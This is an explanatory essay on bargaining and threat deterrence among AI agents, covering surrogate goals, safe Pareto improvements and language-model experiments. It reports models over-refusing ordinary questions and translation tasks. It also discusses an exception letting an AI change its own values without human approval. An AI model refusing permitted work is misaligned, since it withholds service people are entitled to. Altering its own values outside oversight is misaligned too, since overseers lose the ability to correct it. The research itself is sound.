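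Suppose an extortionist threatens to burn down a $100 shed unless the owner pays $5. If burning it costs the extortionist $1 in effort and risk, the owner must pay less than one time in six to make the threat unprofitable. An owner who follows this policy and is threatened anyway loses about $84 on average, far more than the $5 demanded. If burning the shed instead costs the extortionist $20, the owner can pay almost 80% of the time, and the average loss falls to about $24. Probabilistic rejection therefore loses the owner much less when the threat is expensive to carry out. When the threat costs the extortionist little, the policy is almost the same as always refusing. Samin recommends outright refusal when the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs.

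Spite makes deterrence harder because a spiteful threatener loses less by carrying out a threat. If the threatener enjoys carrying it out enough to outweigh the other losses, *c* is negative, and the threat is profitable however likely the target is to refuse. The target may do better by paying, just as people pay to protect themselves from floods, but paying gives others a reason to become spiteful or pretend to be.

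Samin does not count every unpleasant consequence as a threat. A bank that repossesses a house to recover its money would do so even if this persuaded nobody else to pay, so refusing to pay the mortgage is a mistake. The target must therefore work out why the other side would act. A driver should swerve to avoid a falling rock, because swerving doesn't cause more rocks to fall. But if drivers always swerve for rocks, an extortionist has a reason to become as unresponsive as a rock. Samin would therefore swerve for natural rocks but not for those that someone created to influence drivers.

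A reply to *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* similarly argues that refusal punishes the earlier decision to become a rock, even if the rock itself can no longer respond. The post's author later found a flaw involving agents that became rocks without knowing whether others would yield. Yielding only to those rocks wouldn't encourage anyone trying to exploit an agent's leniency, but agents that committed blindly would still win.

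### Who decides what is fair

The rule specifies how an agent should respond to unfair offers but not which offers are unfair. Yudkowsky's 2013 post assumes a "magical" definition of the fair outcome. Most bargains have no split that seems as obvious as dividing $10 equally, because they involve goods that the parties value differently. Doubling all the numbers in an agent's utility function changes none of its choices, so there is no neutral way to give two agents equal amounts of utility. *Cooperative Oracles*, a 2017 post, extends the idea to games with many players by giving each one a set of outcomes in which it doesn't feel exploited, but it assumes these sets too.

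One candidate for a fair split is the Shapley value, which gives each party the average amount it adds across every order in which the parties could join. Either player in the ultimatum game adds $10 by joining second and nothing by joining first, so each gets $5. Samin says people might use the Shapley value, but he expects that other agents may have very different ideas of fairness.

The formula works just as well for a greedy responder. A responder who considers $9 their fair share could accept an even split slightly less than one time in five, because the proposer would keep $5 instead of the $1 the responder considers fair. This policy would get the responder $9 from a proposer who simply maximises expected money. It would fail against a proposer who follows Yudkowsky's rule and considers $5 fair, but so would many other greedy policies. The main reason to favour $5 is that it treats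 the players symmetrically, so agents who cannot communicate might each expect the other to choose it.

Refusing an unfair offer can also look like a threat. A proposer who planned to keep $9 could complain that the responder is threatening to hurt them both unless the offer improves. If agents should never give in to threats, it's not obvious why the proposer should give in to this one. To distinguish refusing an unfair offer from making a threat, defenders of refusal need some idea of a legitimate share, which can't be derived from the payoffs alone.

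Agents could revise their ideas of fairness after repeated rejections. The children in *Planecrash* do this and gradually reach more deals. Samin thinks this makes sense for children learning to play together, but he would be much more reluctant to do so when dealing with aliens, since they could exploit it by rejecting his offers. Agents that never revise their views can't be exploited this way, but they may keep losing value because of the same disagreement.

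### Whether capable agents would avoid commitment races

Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that "act like idiots" when they meet an opponent who seems committed. If somebody demanded $6 from him, he would offer it with a probability slightly below 5/6, even if they had committed to the demand before he made his own commitment. He expects the correct version of this reasoning to apply to other bargaining problems.

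Kokotajlo largely agrees with Yudkowsky about agents that deserve to be called rational. His argument was about consequentialists in a narrow sense that excludes agents following Yudkowsky's rule. But he is not confident that the AI systems people build will be so wise. Developers might build an AI to follow causal decision theory or to choose the best response to its opponent, because experts commonly treat these as standards of rationality. An AI might also pick up such ideas from its surroundings early on. Narrow consequentialism works well when an agent acts alone, so training might not reveal the problem until the agent is already in a commitment race.

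Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, doubts that anyone knows the right solution even in theory. He has worked on the problem on and off since 2009, and thinks he and others got stuck at roughly the same point. Yudkowsky has described what he would do in one game, but Dai doesn't know how to turn this into a general decision theory, even an informal one. The solution might instead be for everyone to race as cleverly as possible, or to mix racing with trade. Yudkowsky replied that there was "some basic structural issue here which I don't know how to resolve". He said he had been describing properties a solution should have, and could not derive one from first principles.

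The arithmetic shows that an agent can make unfair demands on it unprofitable, but not that every capable agent would choose to do so.

Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, argues in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023) that the rule prevents conflict only if almost all capable agents adopt it, or if those who don't will adjust their demands to it. Agents might not all adopt it even if they share a decision theory, because they could still model the situation differently or rely on different evidence. Those who don't adopt it may not adjust their demands either. An agent that follows the rule refuses to adjust to other agents' demands so that they can't exploit it, and other agents may do the same.

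For example, suppose an agent must choose its demand before it learns anything about its counterpart. It believes that 30% of counterparts would accept $1 and that the rest would reject it often enough that demanding $9 from them would earn $4.90 on average. Demanding $9 is then worth about $6.13, so the agent commits to it. If its counterpart follows the rule, the deal fails about 46% of the time, and the agent would have done better to ask for $5.

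DiGiovanni also criticises Yudkowsky's 2013 idea of moving through deals that are progressively worse for both sides until the two agents meet. He imagines two AIs, Friendly, which shares human values, and Clippy, which doesn't. Clippy is confident that Friendly would back down in a fight, but worries that Friendly will demand more if both agree to a procedure that makes disagreement less damaging, so Clippy opts out. Friendly could promise not to raise its demand, but Clippy would need to verify what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had refused to take part.

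*Taboo "equilibrium"*, a later post by DiGiovanni, explains why an agent like Clippy might prefer not to find out more about Friendly before committing. Suppose Alice and Bob each write a program to bargain for them and register it on a trusted server. Bob could read Alice's program before choosing his own, but Alice might write hers to demand more if he does. Looking first, like promising to back down, invites higher demands, so Bob may prefer to commit without looking.

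Past behaviour might help Alice and Bob predict each other, but their earlier interactions may have involved much lower stakes, and their beliefs may have changed since. DiGiovanni suggests that capable agents could fall into several groups, with each agent able to predict only members of its own group accurately. Still, in his 2023 post, he expected smart agents to avoid catastrophic conflict in most cases, partly because fair demands are compatible with more agents' policies than aggressive demands are.

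Kokotajlo grants that an agent that refuses to be exploited can still be harmed, just as a rock can't be exploited but can be smashed. He is still optimistic, because committing to bully others is attractive only if enough of them are likely to yield. If many agents have defences against exploitation, bullies will waste resources and may provoke others to unite against them. He also doubts that AI systems will start out as narrow consequentialists unless people build them that way, since their training will probably have taught them some of these defences. They could learn from the history of human fairness norms and put off thinking about hostile rivals until they had found a good bargaining policy.

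Dai is less reassured by the human record. People give in to all sorts of threats, and AI systems that learn from people or defer to them may do the same. Future threats may also be unlike any people have faced. Kokotajlo replied that most people would probably pay to free a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping for ransom isn't a major problem in most countries because governments suppress it. This is good reason to think a society can function even if its members often yield to threats, but it is weaker evidence about powerful AI systems that meet before anyone can police them. Kokotajlo himself expected AI systems to create a stable society after some squabbling, but still considered the risk unacceptably high.

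The disagreement resurfaced in 2026, when Samin commented on the Center on Long-Term Risk's research agenda. He expected smart agents that follow logical decision theory to solve the problem straightforwardly, and pointed to his account of probabilistic rejection. DiGiovanni agreed that threatening someone known to follow this policy would be a mistake, but answered that the threatener might have committed earlier, when it expected a different policy. In his account, Samin would apply the same probabilities to opponents that have already committed, so that committing doesn't benefit them and the two sides still often reach a deal.

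DiGiovanni is right that this doesn't prevent mistaken commitments, but the harm they do depends on what the agents are bargaining over. If an agent has mistakenly committed to demanding $6 out of $10, Samin's policy still produces a deal about five times in six. If it has committed to a threat that gains it 100 if the target gives in and costs it 1 to carry out, the target must refuse more than 99% of the time, so the agent will almost always carry out the threat.

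## The case for surrogate goals and other ways to make failed bargaining less harmful

Refusing to give in to threats discourages people from making them, but it doesn't help a target whose threatener carries out the threat anyway. Surrogate goals and similar devices are meant to make such failures less harmful, without settling who gets what or how often bargaining fails.

### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that an agent adopts to draw threats away from what its owner values. The owner isn't harmed if the surrogate goal is frustrated. Caspar Oesterheld proposed the idea in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*, and Tobias Baumann coined the term a year later.

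Baumann's *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* describes a woman who fears death threats and makes herself care intensely that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across ever exists. An extortionist can now threaten to make such a sphere instead of threatening to kill her. If she refuses to pay, the only result is the sphere. People can't easily change their goals like this, but developers might be able to build such a goal into an AI system.

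*Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives a more ordinary example. Bob lets an AI agent make some of his business decisions. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless the agent withdraws from the local market. Bob could tell the agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 of her own money as about the advertisements, so that she can threaten to burn the money instead.

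Suppose the agent yields 60% of the time, Alice always carries out her threat when the agent refuses, and the advertisements would do Bob $500 of harm.

| | Alice threatens to advertise | Alice threatens to burn $100 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that Alice gets the market | 60% | 60% |
| Alice's average spending | $40 | $40 |
| Bob's average harm from executed threats | $200 | $0 |

Alice's prospects are the same either way. Bob still loses the market 60% of the time, but he no longer suffers when his agent refuses.

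For this to work, the agent must yield equally often to both threats, and Alice must believe that it will. If she thinks the agent cares less about burned money, she will keep threatening to advertise. If the agent yields more often to the new threat, she has more reason to make threats. If the agent treats both threats exactly alike, she has no reason to switch, so Bob might have it treat a threat to burn $99 like a threat to spend $100 on advertisements. He could instead make it yield less often to advertising threats, but a threatener who hadn't heard of the surrogate goal would still threaten to advertise, the agent would yield less often, and Bob would suffer more advertising.

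Baumann wants a surrogate goal to leave threats about as attractive as they were before. If a change made threats less profitable, threateners might punish agents for adopting it, and they would aim the punishment at the original goal. He suggests adopting the surrogate goal first and considering tougher policies afterwards, when any punishment should fall on the surrogate. Surrogate goals and tougher policies could work well together. When a threatener loses little by carrying out a threat, the target can deter it only by refusing almost every time, and a surrogate goal could make those refusals harmless.

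The choice of surrogate goal matters too. Platinum spheres of one exact size almost never occur naturally, so the woman won't spend her life preventing them. A goal of preventing murder would be useless to her, because a death threat would target both goals. Baumann also suggests having her object more to bigger spheres, so that an extortionist who wants to raise the stakes can threaten to make a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.

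Yudkowsky, who considered a similar idea independently, objected that such an agent would not be stable. Once it really cared about spheres, it would have a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal, or to stop caring about them. Baumann replied that the agent could commit to keeping its new goals. An updateless agent might not need to change its goals, because it could follow a policy of treating threats about spheres as if they were death threats.

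### Safe Pareto improvements

A Pareto improvement makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. To tell whether a deal is a Pareto improvement, the parties usually need to know what would happen without it. In Chicken, a driver who is sure the other will swerve would refuse to toss a coin over who swerves, even though the toss may look better than risking a crash.

In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021) look for changes that avoid this difficulty when each party delegates a game to a representative. A safe Pareto improvement is a new set of instructions that is certain to leave every party at least as well off as telling the representatives to play the original game, no matter how they would have played it.

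Their main example is the Demand Game. Two countries, Aliceland and Bobbesia, both want a desert that contains oil. Each sends a representative, who chooses whether to demand the desert and whether to bring an army. An armed country can invade an unarmed one, so both representatives would normally bring armies. If both then demand the desert, there is a war. The countries could instead agree to send their representatives without armies, but pay them as if conflicting demands still led to war.

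| Demands | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs that guide the unarmed representatives | What the countries get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same demands. The countries get the same results, except that two conflicting demands no longer start a war. Neither country has to predict what the representatives will do. For example, if each representative would demand the desert a quarter of the time, war would break out one time in 16 without the agreement, and the agreement would raise each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1.

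The argument assumes that the representatives never choose an option that is worse than some alternative no matter what the other side does, and that they play two games the same way if the games differ only in their labels. The agreement must also bind both countries, since either could gain by secretly sending an army.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, add an outside investor. In their version of Chicken, each driver loses 9 points in a crash, and every other outcome gives the two drivers 6 points in total. Instead of driving, they write down "dare" or "swerve". If both write "dare", they choose an outcome worth 6 points and pay the investor 24, which leaves each with −9, as if they had crashed. Their incentives stay the same, but they can sell the investor the right to that payment beforehand. If each dares one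 time in six, both dare one time in 36, so the right is worth 24/36, or two-thirds of a point, which they split. This only works if they can transfer whatever the points represent, and if the sale doesn't change how they play.

### Renegotiation and simulated conflict

Agents could also arrange beforehand to replace conflict with a less harmful outcome if their demands clash. The Center on Long-Term Risk describes two AI systems negotiating over the values of a successor. System A demands a 50% share. System B demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if A refuses. Without such an arrangement, B triggers the device.

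Suppose each system instead submits a program that can read the other's. A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. But if both programs allow renegotiation, each responds to the incompatible demands by proposing that they fight for control without doomsday devices. Because the proposals match, they fight without them. Against a program that doesn't renegotiate, each acts as it would have originally.

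A fight for control could still be terrible, so the systems might do better to simulate it and accept the result. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, instead suggest a lottery in which each system's odds of winning match its odds in the fight.

They also study when an agent would choose to renegotiate without having agreed to do so. In one example, two AI assistants are scheduling a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 points to one principal and 1 to the other, the second is worth the reverse, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants pick different slots, nobody meets and both principals get nothing. Each assistant might insist on its principal's favourite slot because it expects the other to give way. If both are willing to fall back on the third slot, each principal gets 1 point instead of nothing.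 The other side would have got the same 1 point by giving way, so offering the fallback doesn't reward it for insisting.

DiGiovanni and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Under certain assumptions about what agents believe, each agent expects to do at least as well by offering a suitable fallback as by not offering one. If all of them offer such a fallback, each gets at least as much as in the efficient outcome it likes least. An outcome is efficient if no alternative would help one side without hurting the other.

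The value of this guarantee depends on what happens when talks fail. In the ultimatum game it adds nothing, because a player's least favourite efficient split gives them nothing, the same as a rejection. But if failure would lead to a war that costs each side $50, the guarantee saves each side that $50. Renegotiation is therefore much more useful against threats and wars than against unfair offers.

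The proof assumes that agents can read each other's programs, know each other's payoffs and choose their programs independently. It also assumes they are certain that nobody will punish them for being willing to renegotiate. That last assumption seems reasonable if opponents would lose the fallback by bargaining harder. But the Center on Long-Term Risk acknowledges that the published procedure offers the fallback even to opponents who bargain harder, so they have little to lose. Making the fallback conditional appears to fix this, though the Center has yet to confirm it formally. Opponents might also bargain harder against every agent that offers renegotiation, without examining the details of its program.

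### Why threats might still hit the original goal

Bob may not know how much each threat would cost Alice. Suppose her brother owns the local newspaper and sells her $100 of advertising for $80. She would rather threaten to advertise than to burn $100, so the surrogate goal fails. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann suggests making the surrogate a more attractive target. For instance, Bob's agent could treat a threat to burn $75 like a threat to buy $100 of advertising.

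But this makes threats cheaper for everyone. Suppose a rival without a newspaper in the family values the market at $60. If the agent yields 60% of the time, a threat is worth $36 to this rival. The expected cost of carrying it out when it fails is $40 if the rival must burn $100, but only $30 if burning $75 is enough, so Bob has given the rival a reason to threaten him. The less Bob knows about threateners, the more he must concede to be confident of deflecting their threats.

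Baumann also sees a conflict between making a surrogate goal believable and keeping it harmless. People often infer what an agent cares about from what it does, so an agent that does nothing to prevent platinum spheres doesn't seem to care about them. But an agent that spends its time hunting for platinum wastes its owner's money. Developers could avoid this conflict by making an AI system's goals open to inspection.

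Some threats have no obvious harmless equivalent. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a hostile advertising campaign might also hurt a third company, whereas burning money wouldn't. Bob's agent could respond to the campaign with favourable advertisements, but it's not clear what the equivalent response to burning money would be.

### Whether protected agents would demand more

Agents that expect conflicts to be harmless may bargain more aggressively, just as a person with good insurance may take more risks. Suppose leaving the market would cost Bob $300, which is better than suffering $500 of hostile advertising but much worse than watching Alice burn $100. Once his agent has the surrogate goal, Bob would like it to refuse to leave every time. But if he makes that change, Alice gains nothing by threatening to burn money, so she goes back to threatening to advertise.

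Bob must therefore not change how willing the agent is to yield, and he must convince Alice that he hasn't. The Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two versions of this requirement. Under participation independence, an agent demands the same amount whether or not its counterpart takes part in the safer arrangement. Under foreknowledge independence, it demands what it would have demanded if it had known from the start that the counterpart wouldn't take part. An agent that always demands 60% meets the first condition but fails the second if it would have demanded only 50% without the prospect of a safer conflict.

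The second condition is much harder to verify. Oesterheld gives the example of someone who plans to hand over their resources in 20 years to an AI with a surrogate goal, and who makes many decisions differently until then because of that plan. Behavior can also change without anyone intending it. If companies with tougher agents earn more once conflicts are harmless, other companies may copy them, and threateners will have less reason to accept the surrogate.

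The best solution is probably for Bob to give his agent the surrogate goal early and let that agent make the later bargaining decisions. The agent would itself want to stop Alice from burning money, so it would have no reason to become reckless. This works less well if Bob can still replace the agent, or if he decided how it should bargain before giving it the goal. It is also unclear whether foreknowledge independence is necessary.

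### Which improvement, and compared with what

Even if both sides want a safer form of conflict, they may disagree about which one. A country with a strong army might accept a simulated war, while its rival wants a coin toss. If each rejects the other's proposal, they may end up fighting the real war. DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve this by letting each agent propose a set of acceptable outcomes. The agents then choose from the outcomes that appear in both sets. Their result guarantees the fallback, but not that the agents will agree on anything better.

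Sauerberg and Oesterheld generated 50,000 random two-player games at each size from three to nine options per player. Allowing the players to pay each other made safe Pareto improvements considerably more common and more valuable. But it also tended to make it harder to bargain over which improvement to choose, since payments let one side gain at the other's expense.

Oesterheld has raised a more basic problem, which the Center on Long-Term Risk calls the justification gap. In the Demand Game, the safer instructions are better than telling the representatives to play the original game, but not necessarily better than every other option. Aliceland might order its representative to demand the desert no matter what, hoping that Bobbesia backs down and leaves it with 2 points. The proof that both countries gain from sending unarmed representatives doesn't give Aliceland a reason to abandon this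 plan.

One response is to use improvements that work whatever strategies the agents start with. Renegotiation programs do this, because an agent can attach one to an aggressive demand as easily as to a modest one. Aliceland could still demand the whole desert, but it would have a safer way to fight if Bobbesia demanded it too. This solves much of the problem, although Aliceland must still believe that offering to renegotiate won't weaken its position.

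### Surrogate goals in language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tested whether language models could treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They wrote 101 scenarios with the help of GPT-4. In one, a fraudulent company tells a restaurant owner to buy a place in its online directory, or it will spread damaging rumours. In the surrogate version, it threatens to burn the same amount of its own money. The researchers sampled 20 responses to each scenario and tried four methods:

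- **Prompting:** they explained surrogate goals to the model and told it to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** they trained the model on examples of the desired responses.
- **Three steps:** one prompt asked whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat, a second translated it into the ordinary threat, and a third asked for a response without mentioning surrogate goals.
- **Three steps with a trained translator:** they also fine-tuned the model that did the translation.

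The researchers measured success by comparing how often a model gave in to the surrogate threat with how often it had originally given in to the ordinary one. They squared the difference for each scenario and averaged the results, so a score of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

Fine-tuning came closest to the original behaviour, the three-step method was a close second, and prompting did much worse. However, the researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5, and that model refused to translate so many threats that the three-step method had results for only 55 of the 101 scenarios. The evidence that fine-tuning beats the three-step method is therefore weaker than the evidence that both beat prompting.

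The three-step method had the fewest side effects. The researchers tested this with 1,216 situations in which the models could stop money from burning but nobody was making a threat. The three-step method changed the models' choices by about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning and more than 10 for prompting without step-by-step reasoning. Prompting also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on tests of general ability, apparently because it refused more questions. GPT-4 scored about as well as before, but it became far more likely to refuse when asked whether it agreed with various statements.

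The models were often bad at responding to threats even without a surrogate goal. In early tests, some never gave in, which would have made the experiment trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to serious ones, for example when the threat was to spend $100 baking pineapple pizzas. The researchers suspect this is because people who make odd threats in the training text usually have a reason to think the threats will work. They had to tell the models to ignore pointless threats before they could test the surrogate goal.

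These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their refusals and mistakes are weak evidence about current systems. The experiment also had no threatener, a limitation that testing newer models would not fix. It showed that developers can get a model to respond to the two threats in nearly the same way, but it did not test whether a real threatener would believe this and switch to the harmless threat.

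### Keeping the option open

If these devices benefit everyone, capable AI systems might adopt them without help. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks they probably will, but that the stakes are high enough to justify making it more likely. Its main worry is that AI systems or their developers will make hasty commitments that rule the devices out before anyone has considered using them.

For example, developers might sensibly forbid an AI system to change its values without human approval. But if a war between AI systems wiped out humanity, nobody would be left to approve a surrogate goal. The Center suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the system cannot reach any humans. It considers the added risk minimal, though the exception would rely on the system to judge correctly that nobody was left to ask and that its new goal was a harmless surrogate.

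The Center's 2026 agenda includes testing whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering safer ones. The Center also plans to study when agents would choose safe Pareto improvements, and to persuade AI companies to keep that option open where doing so takes little effort or money. It hopes to hand some of the research to AI systems, but has found that current models are mostly poor at reasoning about the subject.

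Surrogate goals may work only if an agent adopts them before it makes any other bargaining commitments, which is a reason to adopt them early. But the Center doesn't yet know exactly which conditions make other agents willing to cooperate, and a badly designed early commitment could rule out a better one. Training models to be wary of commitments in general might not help either, because it could delay the commitments that surrogate goals and similar devices need.
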